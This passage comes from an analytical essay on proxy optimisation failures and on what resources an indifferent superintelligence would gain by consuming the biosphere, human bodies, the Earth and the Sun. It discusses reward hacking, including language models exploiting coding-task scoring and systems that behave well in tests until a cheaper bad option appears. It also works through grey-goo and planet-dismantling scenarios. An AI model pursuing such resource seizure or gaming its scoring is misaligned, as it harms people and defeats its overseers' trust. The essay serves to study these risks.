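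Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, about harm. It assumes that, for any level of value, the states within budget that are at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the budget or becomes worse than that level. The robot can then take the world below any level of value if the lower bound of a feature the proxy omits is low enough. Among the states within budget at or above a given level, one has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by lowering the omitted feature further and using the resources this frees, so it must end up below the level. In Neth's example, if beauty could go down to −10, the optimiser would take it there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the sum would end at about −5.7.

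Neth objects that real lower bounds may not be low enough for this. With a lower bound of zero, an optimiser that starts from *x* = *y* = 2 raises the sum from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. He also objects that the theorem excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. Every state meets a utility threshold set below that limit, and since the compactness condition ignores the lower bounds on features, the set of states that meet the threshold and stay within the budget is unbounded. But proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If the true value in the example is an S-shaped function of *x* + *y* bounded between 0 and 1, the optimiser still goes to the same corner, which is still the wrong outcome.

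Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that are easier to check:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, optimising the proxy fails to reach the best state. If Actual Balance holds, it eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds if the world starts at *x* = *y* = 3, where the sum is 6, because no state without beauty that is within the budget scores more than 4.25. It does not hold if the world starts at *x* = *y* = 2.

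Neth also calculates that optimising happiness alone leaves people 2.4 units short of the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to find out what they really value and optimise that instead. If they start at *x* = *y* = 3, they end up 1.75 units worse off than they began. He stresses that these results concern the long run. The theorem gives the end point of the optimisation but not how soon the robot gets there.

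Actual Balance is easy to accept if one of the unmentioned features is the number of people alive, because few people would swap the present world for any world with nobody in it. The argument is weaker where it claims that the optimiser would drive that number to its minimum. Whether it would do so depends on the resources needed to lower the number.

### Proxies that include everything

A proxy may also include every feature and still get some of the values wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurate a proxy must be to rule out causing a catastrophe. In the paper's simplest model, where the world has a limited number of possible states and people regard none of them as perfect, a single wrong score is enough for the proxy to lead to catastrophe.

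Their example is an AI that sets the switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7, turning the other at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The AI's proxy matches people's scores for the first three states but gives the crash a 1. The more powerfully the AI optimises, the more certain the crash becomes. This proves that a nearly correct proxy can be catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce one. A scoring error in one of the other states might do no harm.

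The model has no explicit costs, but it does represent the optimiser's power. One type of optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe starts with the probability that each state would have without its influence. It multiplies each probability by *e* to the power of *k* times the state's score, where *k* is its optimising power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the crash would happen by itself one time in a thousand and the other three states are equally likely. The probability of a crash is then below 1 per cent when *k* is 10 and over 98 per cent when *k* is 100. If a low starting probability stands for an outcome that is hard to bring about, the difficulty protects people only from a weak optimiser.

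For this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks one of the top-scoring actions rather than always picking the best.

### When lowering a feature has a cost of its own

In step 2 of their proof, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that having less of a feature always frees resources. But getting rid of something often takes work. A farmer who wants to grow more wheat can gain land by clearing a wood, but first he has to fell the trees and dig out the stumps. This work is an *adjustment cost*, the part of an optimiser's conversion cost that comes from changing the present state, whatever the new state is.

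Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Neth include adjustment costs, but it is easy to add one to Neth's example. Suppose the world starts at *x* = *y* = 3 and removing beauty takes *a* units of budget for every unit removed. As long as *y* is no higher than 3, the budget becomes

2ˣ + 2ʸ + *a*(3 − *y*) ≤ 20

The optimiser still maximises *x*, so it picks the *y* that minimises 2ʸ + *a*(3 − *y*). When *y* is close to 3, removing beauty saves about 5.5 units of budget per unit removed. This rate falls as beauty gets scarcer, to about 0.7 when *y* is close to 0. The optimiser therefore removes beauty until the rate falls to *a*, which happens where 2ʸ × ln 2 = *a*.

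| Adjustment cost (*a*) | Final beauty (*y*) | Final happiness (*x*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 3.82 | 5.35 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 3.59 | 6.44 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |

If *a* is 2, the optimiser stops at about *y* = 1.53, and people are worse off than at the start but much better off than they would be without the adjustment cost. If *a* is 6, removing any beauty would take more budget than it saved, so the optimiser leaves *y* at 3. The starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units of budget, and the optimiser spends the other four on happiness. The sum rises above its starting value of 6, even though the optimiser's target gives beauty no more weight than before.

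A small adjustment cost does harm, however. If *a* is 0.5, the optimiser still removes all the beauty, and doing so uses up 1.5 units of budget that could have gone to happiness.

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must keep every unmentioned feature at its present level, which has the same effect as a very high adjustment cost. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain for people. They admit that such a robot would be hard to build, because the list of features it must not affect is long and mostly unknown. A high enough adjustment cost makes the list unnecessary, but it protects only the features that happen to be hard to remove, and how hard a feature is to remove may have little to do with how much people value it.

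Their other remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. This works in the model if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. Neth doubts it would help much in practice, since people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about.

The effect of an adjustment cost also depends on how long the optimiser expects to benefit from the change. Suppose the budget of 20 is a yearly income and the optimiser pays for the removal only once. An adjustment cost of 6 spread over ten years is 0.6 a year, which is less than the 0.7 a year saved by removing the last of the beauty, so the optimiser removes all of it. A one-off cost that fully protects something from an optimiser planning one year ahead may therefore not protect it at all from one planning ten years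 ahead.

In an online discussion of the model, a commenter objected that it rules out improving two features at once. Someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no particular reason can move to the bed and be better off in every way. Better designs and peace agreements can also benefit everyone involved, but in the model, improving one feature always makes another worse.

The objection is partly right. The model does allow joint gains while some of the budget is unused. From *x* = *y* = 2, which uses only 8 of the 20 units, an optimiser could raise both features to 3.32. We can think of the person on the floor as being in such a state. But the model excludes discoveries that make the budget go further, and features that help to produce other features. For example, a firm that saves money by neglecting its workers' health may lose more in output than it saves. In that case, improving their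 health saves the firm money, up to a point. The cost function then no longer rises with every feature, and the proof fails at step 2 for the same reason as it does with a high adjustment cost.

### The cheapest thing that counts

A limited budget also affects what form the target takes. Suppose an optimiser has a million watts of power and is maximising the number of smiling faces that a sensor counts. A living person needs about 100 watts, while a small lit picture of a smiling face needs 0.1, so the optimiser can support 10,000 smiling people or light 10 million pictures. If the sensor counts a picture the same as a person, the optimiser will make pictures.

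If each item of a given version takes *c* units of a budget *B* and adds *v* to the score, the optimiser can score *B* × *v*/*c* by making only that version. It therefore makes the version with the highest *v*/*c*, which may look nothing like what the designers intended.

A better sensor may not be enough. If it recognises 99 per cent of the pictures as fakes, the 100,000 it misses still outnumber the people by ten to one. Because a person takes a thousand times as much power as a picture, the sensor has to catch more than 99.9 per cent of the pictures before people become the better choice. An adjustment cost doesn't help much either. If the 10,000 people are already there, replacing them with pictures is worthwhile unless the change permanently ties up more than 99.9 per cent of the optimiser's power supply. Beauty was easier to protect in Neth's example because giving up the last unit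 of it added so little happiness.

This kind of example goes back to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* recounts that he suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. As with paperclips, the AI gets the highest count by making each smile as small as possible.

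Arbital uses the term *edge instantiation* for the general pattern in which the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme case that people would hardly recognise as what they asked for. The article draws on computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is a precise version of this. The target leaves out the size of a smile, and a larger smile takes up more matter, so the optimiser reduces the size to its lower bound, the smallest thing that still counts as a smile.

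The pattern is also hard to fix by banning bad solutions one at a time. In another of Arbital's examples, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron and it floods the whole workplace. They then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build machines, which build more machines and flood the workplace again. If the designers of the smile counter ban pictures, the optimiser moves on to whatever still counts and takes the fewest resources, perhaps a plastic mask. It gets to living people only when the designers have ruled out everything that takes fewer resources.

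### Would a learned target count the cheap version?

Developers today mostly train AI systems on many examples instead of writing a target by hand. A system that had learned people's judgements well would probably not count the pictures as happy people, since few people would agree that a wall of lit pictures contains 10 million of them. If a picture scores exactly zero, *v*/*c* is also zero, so lowering the cost cannot make the picture attractive to the system.

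This is a good reply to the crudest examples. The smiley-face example assumes a target that covers only the look of a smile, and a system that can understand a whole conversation may well learn something closer to what people mean. But a near-zero score for a picture is not enough. At the power requirements above, a picture has to score less than a thousandth as much as a living person, or less than a hundred-thousandth if the power it needs falls to 0.001 watts. The training examples may contain nothing that would make the target that accurate, especially for objects that nobody has made yet.

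Tests may not reveal the problem either. Arbital points out that an AI with few options may have no way to produce smiles except by making people happy, so it seems to work as intended until it becomes more capable. Resource requirements can also hide the problem. Suppose a fake that fools the sensor takes 200 watts at first. The optimiser then chooses living people, and its designers find nothing wrong. Once better technology brings the fake below 100 watts, the optimiser switches, though its target has not changed. An AI's good behaviour while the bad option takes more resources is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once that option takes fewer. Current language models already exploit flaws in the scoring of some coding tasks, where an exploit can take less work than a solution.

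Time can have the same effect as energy. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can go to its real goal or stay at an intermediate stage that is useful only as a means. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then spend 999 steps in an ordinary state without any reward, so it averages 0.1 per step. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives 5 for every step at the intermediate stage. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there and never goes on to the goal, because 5 per step is far more than 0.1, even though it is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal.

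### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

In these examples, the version that needs fewer resources is worthless to people. Resource requirements might also favour good or bad outcomes when an optimiser's target is experience itself. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) discusses this question for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge the world by its total pleasure minus its total pain. He imagines computer hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls "hedonium", and a counterpart for pain, "dolorium". He argues that if a civilisation that had spread through the galaxy devoted a significant share of its resources to either, the pleasure and pain of all the animals on Earth would be negligible in comparison.

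Shulman expects by default that hedonium produces as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium produces units of pain. He accepts that pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals. An animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so evolution may have made the injury feel worse than the mating feels good. But a designer who wants as much pleasure or pain as possible does not have to copy this. If Shulman is right, a unit of either takes the same energy to produce, and the balance depends on how much of each the optimisers want to make. He thinks that even quite weak benevolence could then be enough for a good outcome.

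The commenter Gwern replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, pleasure will take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage because this helped animals, and that artificial minds need not have the same connection.

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question of whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking the same about fear and pride. Nobody could say without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering points to views on which complete contentment, with no unmet needs, is the limit of pleasure. On those views, it makes little sense to expect the best pleasure to be as intense as the worst suffering. Shulman's symmetry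 is therefore a starting assumption that depends on a way of measuring experience nobody has worked out.

Knutsson adds that *H* and *D* leave out the resources needed to create the hardware, which could be lower for pain even if both kinds are equally efficient to run. How much this matters depends on how long the hardware runs. Suppose dolorium takes 100 units of energy to build, hedonium takes 300, and each then uses one unit an hour. Building and running hedonium takes twice as much energy over 100 hours (400 units against 200), but only about 2 per cent more over 10,000 hours.

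## What the Earth, its life and its people would yield

Whether an advanced AI would gain much by taking the Earth's resources depends on how much energy and useful material the planet and its living things hold, and how much the AI would use up extracting them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give two figures to support their view that stripping the biosphere would be worthwhile. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, roughly as much as three litres of petrol. Both figures originate with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. The sunlight figure is a maximum, for eight hours under a cloudless sky. Freitas got the chemical energy figure, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by multiplying 10 kilograms of living matter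 per square metre by 10⁷ joules per kilogram.

### A stock worth ten days of sunlight

The biomass (the living matter) on a piece of land holds about as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in ten days. An AI can burn the biomass only once, but each square metre receives up to 3.65 × 10⁹ joules of sunlight every year, 36 times the energy in its biomass.

Ten days is a low estimate, because no collector captures all the light. At the 30 per cent efficiency that Freitas assumes elsewhere, collectors would take 33 days. His estimate of the total mass of living things, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, also works out at about 33 kilograms per square metre of land rather than 10. He calculates that burning all of it would release about 10²³ joules, which collectors covering all the land would take about six months to gather. On any of these figures, sunlight would supply more energy than the biomass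 within a year.

Harvesting living plants would yield far less energy than replacing them with solar collectors. By Freitas's figures, the world's plants store energy at 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, while collectors on all the land could capture about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 40 times as much. An AI that needs energy therefore has a reason to clear a forest even if it has no use for the wood.

Biomass is more valuable for starting quickly, since an AI can burn wood before it has built any collectors. Suppose a square metre of collector weighs one kilogram and takes 100 million joules to build. It then needs 33 days to capture enough energy to build another. An AI that starts with one square kilometre of collectors and puts all their energy into building more would cover the world's land after 27 doublings, or about two and a half years. It could skip much of this wait by also burning the biomass on each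 plot to build that plot's first collector, although burning and building would both waste some of the energy.

### Machines that feed on living things

Freitas describes a more exotic use of biomass, the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic robots turn living things into copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a robot. Biomass would suit it because it supplies both carbon and fuel. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, against 0.03 per cent for the Earth's crust. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. Its natural radioactivity gives off less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the designs Freitas considers need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

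He estimates that the simplest robot of this kind would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one robot's descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. But wind would take a month to spread the robots worldwide from one release site, or six hours from 10,000 sites, and a shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that replicators would probably not keep doubling indefinitely, because after some number of copies they would wear out, get damaged or go on to other work.

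Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas uses an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler that building a kilogram of such machinery would give off about 100 million joules of heat. If the heat from burning the whole biosphere stayed in the biomass, where the robots would be working, it would raise the biomass's temperature by about 5,000 degrees. The same heat spread through the oceans and land would warm them by only a hundredth of a degree, but the robots would be far from most of that water and rock. They would therefore have to work slowly enough for the heat to escape into space. Freitas calculates that they would need about 20 months if they were to warm the Earth by no more than about 4°C.

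This time estimate may be too long, because the calculation multiplies 100 MJ by the mass of all living things, which assumes the robots would end up weighing that much. Freitas says elsewhere that the available carbon would support only about 23 per cent of that mass, which would reduce the time to between four and five months.

Freitas chose 4°C because he wanted to know whether people would notice in time to fight back, and he concluded that they would. An AI with nobody to hide from could let the Earth get much hotter. If it let temperatures reach the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days, even by his longer calculation.

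Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite what the biosphere contains, but Freitas also estimates the energy needed to convert it, at 100 MJ per kilogram of robot. A kilogram of living matter contains enough carbon for 0.23 kilograms of robot, which would take 23 MJ to build, but it supplies only about 10 MJ of usable energy. Freitas notes that the conversion might not be able to finish on chemical energy alone.

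Better technology could reverse this. Freitas doubts that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than natural enzymes, and he calculates that living things use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix. At that rate, the 0.23 kilograms would take 8.7 MJ, just under the 10 MJ available. The lowest theoretical figure he quotes is 0.1 MJ per kilogram. Heat losses would then be negligible, but the finished robots would still contain much of the energy, because diamond-like materials are energy-rich.

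However, the energy to convert biomass doesn't have to come from the biomass itself. An AI could build machines from the carbon and get the extra energy from sunlight, if the machines were worth it. It could also just burn the biomass, which takes very little energy, or use no living things at all. Freitas estimates that replicators made from rock and powered by sunlight could match the mass of life on land in about 2.6 years, by which time they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents.

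Freitas also considers replicators that live on air. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney doubts that anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, because most of the larger designs so far need some metals or other heavier elements. This need also matters for machines that feed on living things, because the designs Freitas lists are between 4 and 53 per cent silicon by weight, while the human body is about 0.03 per cent.

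### What is in a human body

Eight billion people with an average mass of 70 kilograms would weigh 5.6 × 10¹¹ kilograms, about one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. That average is a high estimate because many people are children. At 22.9 per cent carbon, they would contain about 1.3 × 10¹¹ kilograms of it. The other carbon figures in this table are Freitas's from 2000, and the last column is calculated from them.

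| Where the carbon is | Amount (kg) | Compared with all human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| The air | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 times |
| All living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8,600 times |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 78,000–156,000 times |
| Carbon dioxide in the sea | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 300,000 times |
| Carbonate rocks | About 10¹⁹ | 78 million times |

Some of these sources are harder to use than a human body. The carbon in carbon dioxide is already fully oxidised, so turning it back into a solid takes energy. But coal lies in thick seams, can't flee as people can, and supplies both carbon and fuel.

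People are an even worse source of materials for computers. All human bodies together contain about 145,000 tonnes of silicon, as much as a cube of ordinary rock 58 metres on each side.

A 70-kilogram body with 11 kilograms of protein and 13 kilograms of fat contains about 700 MJ of energy, based on Freitas's values of 18 MJ per kilogram for animal protein and 39 for fat. That is as much as 37 kilograms of wood contains. The total for 8 billion people is 5.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the Earth receives from the Sun in 32 seconds.

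The net yield is smaller. A body is mostly water, and boiling off about 42 kilograms of it takes roughly 110 MJ, which leaves 590 MJ. If the machine that collects the bodies runs on one kilowatt and spends a week on each person, it uses up all of that energy. An AI that already had machines everywhere might need only minutes per person, which would make the yield positive.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark about atoms therefore describes a very weak motive. An AI could get almost everything people contain in far larger amounts elsewhere, so Christiano is right that even a faint preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain from using their atoms.

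*Message to Any Future AI*, a paper written for future AI systems to read, argues that living humans are worth more to an AI than their atoms. This is easy to believe, since the 700 MJ of energy in a human body is about 194 kilowatt-hours, or $19 worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But an AI also has to consider what living people use. A person runs on about 100 watts, which takes 700 MJ of food every 81 days. Over 50 years that adds up to more than 200 times the energy in the body, before counting farmland, heating or transport. An AI could find a person more useful than the atoms and still not useful enough to justify the resources needed to keep that person alive.

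### Taking planets apart

Living things and soil are a thin layer on a planet of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. To use most of that matter in space, an AI would have to lift it against the Earth's gravity. Scientific American gives the formula for the least energy this takes, the planet's *gravitational binding energy*:

*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the planet's mass and *R* is its radius. The formula describes a sphere of uniform density. The Earth is denser towards the centre, so the result is only approximate.

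For the Earth it gives 2.2 × 10³² joules, and for Mercury 1.8 × 10³⁰. For comparison, the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. AIP's *watt how much energy is there*, a page for physics students, explains how to find this by multiplying the intensity of sunlight at the Earth, 1,361 watts per square metre, by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

The next table applies these numbers to a collector that weighs one kilogram per square metre and stays at its planet's distance from the Sun. As before, it is 30 per cent efficient and takes 100 MJ to build. All the figures except the 1,361 watts are calculated.

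| | Earth | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Binding energy (joules) | 2.2 × 10³² | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output for | 6.8 days | 78 minutes |
| Binding energy per kilogram | 38 MJ | 5.4 MJ |
| Sunlight per square metre | 1,361 watts | About 9,100 watts |
| Time for a collector to repay its energy | 3.9 days | 11 hours |
| The same, if 99 per cent of the lifting energy is wasted | 109 days | 2.7 days |

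The 78 minutes is a measure of energy, not a realistic schedule. thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that aiming all the Sun's power at Mercury would heat it to about 97,000 K and turn it into plasma.

Taking Mercury apart requires about a seventh as much energy per kilogram as taking the Earth apart. But if the AI needs another 100 MJ to turn each kilogram into machinery, the totals are 105 MJ for Mercury and 138 MJ for the Earth, so the Earth's material takes only about 30 per cent more. Mercury's stronger sunlight is a bigger advantage, because a solar collector there produces as much energy as was used to make it much sooner.

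An AI would therefore have good reason to start with Mercury or asteroids once it could reach them. But using the Earth's material would also return the energy it took within four months, even if the lifting were extremely wasteful. The extra energy needed to use the Earth delays its use, and would protect it only if the AI ran out of uses for matter first. Material used on the Earth itself doesn't need to be lifted, so the AI may well begin with the Earth's surface and use the rest later.

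Gravity also gives an AI little reason to stop halfway through dismantling the Earth, because the planet's pull weakens as it shrinks. Lifting the first kilogram off the Earth takes about 63 MJ. Once half the mass has gone, lifting a kilogram takes about 39 MJ (treating the Earth as a uniform sphere). Other parts of the work could get harder as the AI went deeper, since much of the interior is extremely hot.

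How quickly an AI would recover the energy spent taking a planet apart depends on how much of the Sun's output it collects. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp that recovering the energy spent on Mercury would take 174 years. Mercury's binding energy spread over 174 years is about 3 × 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The objection that this is too slow is reasonable for a builder that stops at that level, but an AI that kept turning the rubble into more collectors would recover the energy much faster.

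According to a speculative piece in Communications of the ACM, 10¹⁶ kilograms of uranium and thorium from Mercury would yield more than 2 × 10³⁰ joules in breeder reactors, enough to blow the planet apart. But complete fission releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, so that much fuel would yield less than half the energy required. An AI would also have to find the fuel among some 30 million times as much rock.

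### The Sun's own matter

An AI that wanted matter only for solar collectors might never need the Earth's, because once its collectors caught all the sunlight, adding more would gain nothing. According to *Let's destroy Mercury and build a Dyson sphere*, a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have an area of at least 2.72 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres. At one kilogram per square metre, Mercury has just enough mass to cover it. By the article's own estimate, the project would also need Venus, some outer planets and nearby asteroids, so whether Mercury would be enough depends on how thin the collectors are.

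But an AI might also want matter for computers. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that the maximum speed of a computer is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore value the Sun's mass more than its light. The Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the mass in the solar system, and the next nearest star is over four light-years away. On this argument, a superintelligence would dismantle much of the Sun to build machines, perhaps within 10,000 years.

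The Sun is much harder to take apart than a planet. The formula for a uniform sphere gives a binding energy of 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, equal to about 19 million years of the Sun's output. That is 115,000 MJ per kilogram, or about 3,000 times the figure for the Earth. The real Sun is denser in the middle, which raises the total, but its own heat already supplies part of the energy. Taking it apart in 10,000 years would require about 1,900 times the Sun's power output.

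Even so, the net yield could be very large. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough in principle to lift some 5,500 kilograms out of the Sun. An AI with efficient fusion reactors could power the lifting by fusing a tiny part of the hydrogen it collected. The harder problem would be building enough reactors and getting rid of their waste heat.

An AI would have little need to hurry just to save fuel, because the Sun takes about 15 million years to radiate away a millionth of its mass. It would hurry only if it wanted the machines sooner. The argument also depends on the AI always having a use for more computation and being able to get somewhere near Lloyd's limit, which nobody knows how to do.

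If it is right, the Earth matters very little as a source of material, since its mass is only three millionths of the Sun's.

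## What it would cost to leave the Earth habitable

Even if an AI leaves the Earth's material alone, people still need the Earth to stay cool and sunlight to keep reaching it. An AI that ensures both may have to expand more slowly. The *price of sparing* is the share of its total resources that an AI gives up by keeping people alive or the Earth habitable.

### How much industry the Earth can take

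Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and heat can leave the Earth only as radiation. Since a hotter planet radiates more, extra heat warms the Earth until as much energy leaves as arrives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to estimate how long a civilisation with growing energy use could last on a planet like ours. Their formula comes to

warming = 288 × [(1 + *H*/*A*)^(1/4) − 1]

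where 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, *H* is the waste heat and *A* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. It reflects some 30 per cent and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C.

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the heat this releases warms the Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. The next table applies the formula to an industry that keeps doubling its energy use.

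| Doublings from today | Energy use (watts) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6°C |
| 12 | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 41°C |
| 15 | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 170°C |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 760°C |

Balbi and Lingam identify two thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42°C could make the planet start losing its water to space. At around 12°C of warming, large regions would become too hot for people and most other mammals. Balbi and Lingam's model treats the Earth as a single point and leaves out changes in the atmosphere, so they think it probably understates the warming.

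Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, nine doublings take about 315 years. An automated industry that doubled every year would need nine years. By Freitas's figures, a solar collector captures enough energy to build another in 33 days. An industry that doubled at that rate would need ten months.

Solar power on the ground is a partial exception, because panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this adds at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt the panels absorb. Even so, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C and leave no light for plants.

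An AI could get more power than this from nuclear fusion, but it would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. The deuterium in the oceans holds about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, the rate that warms the Earth by 6°C, the deuterium would last about 50 million years.

Heat would eventually stop the machines as well. But most machines can tolerate more heat than people can, and an AI could design them for it. If it kept expanding on the Earth until its equipment began to fail, it would make the planet uninhabitable several doublings earlier. The heat limit therefore gives an indifferent AI a reason to move its industry into space, but probably only after the Earth has become too hot for people.

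An AI that stopped at nine doublings would give up little in the long run, because even after 15 doublings, industry on the Earth would use less than two billionths of the Sun's output. It might lose time, though, if it could have grown faster on the Earth than in space.

### Boiling the oceans

If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* describes a more drastic scenario, in which an AI boils away the oceans to cool its computers. Heating a kilogram of seawater from 4°C and turning it to steam takes about 2.6 million joules. The oceans weigh about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, so boiling them away would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

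Every ten seconds or so, the Sun gives off enough energy to boil the Earth's oceans. An industry on Earth that produced as much heat as the planet absorbs from sunlight would need about 940 years to boil them, even if none of the heat escaped into space. To do it in ten years, the AI would need about 10¹⁹ watts, which is 19 doublings of humanity's current power use.

The oceans can also be used as a coolant only once. The steam would stay in the air, weighing about 270 times as much as the present atmosphere, and would make it harder for the surface to shed heat. An AI generating 10¹⁹ watts would get ten years of cooling from the oceans and then have to run its machines on a planet at 500°C or more. Boiling the oceans makes sense mainly for an AI that generates very large amounts of power but cannot yet build much in space. If its industry doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow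 from the 6°C limit to 10¹⁹ watts, which is plenty of time to start building in space.

The literal scenario is possible but not very likely, and much less heating would be enough to kill people. At 10¹⁶ watts, warming the top 100 metres of the sea by 6°C would take only about three years, although the deep ocean would take around a century. Whether people survive the heat depends on whether the AI goes far beyond nine doublings while still on the Earth, which it could do without boiling anything.

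### Covering the Sun in about 36 years

A *Dyson swarm* is a very large set of orbiting collectors that captures most of a star's light. The best-known calculation of how fast someone could build one comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach, and they needed a power source for the launches. Their plan is to turn Mercury into mirrors that focus sunlight on generators. It rests on five assumptions:

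- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

Each new batch of collectors provides power to lift more material, so the project grows exponentially. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it leaves in the last four years. The mirrors then have a total area equal to that of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. They weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

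The Earth would go dark only after Mercury had disappeared. Processing takes five years, so the material lifted in the last four years would reach its orbit between about year 32 and year 36. People would have nearly normal sunlight for three decades and then lose most of it in about four years.

The five-year processing time accounts for most of the schedule. If processing took six months and nothing else changed, a rough calculation gives a complete swarm in about six years.

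In the other direction, thequantummilkman objects that the plan ignores heat on Mercury. About two decades in, the power arriving at the planet would melt the launch equipment and the ground under it. Keeping the temperature down would add decades or even millennia. For example, if the surface must stay below 2,000 K, roughly where rock melts, and lifting material produces as much heat as useful work, the AI would need about 840 years to dismantle Mercury, because the planet couldn't radiate the heat away any faster.

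But an AI may not need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely mirror is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much as in the main calculation, the AI would have to lift only 1 per cent of the planet, which would take about 14 years at 2,000 K. It could also mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out. Overheating could therefore give the Earth centuries more sunlight only if the collectors have to be heavy.

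### Leaving a gap for the Earth

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky treats this as the share of the Sun's energy that an AI would lose by leaving a hole in its swarm. The figure is right for the light that the Earth uses, but the hole has to be much larger.

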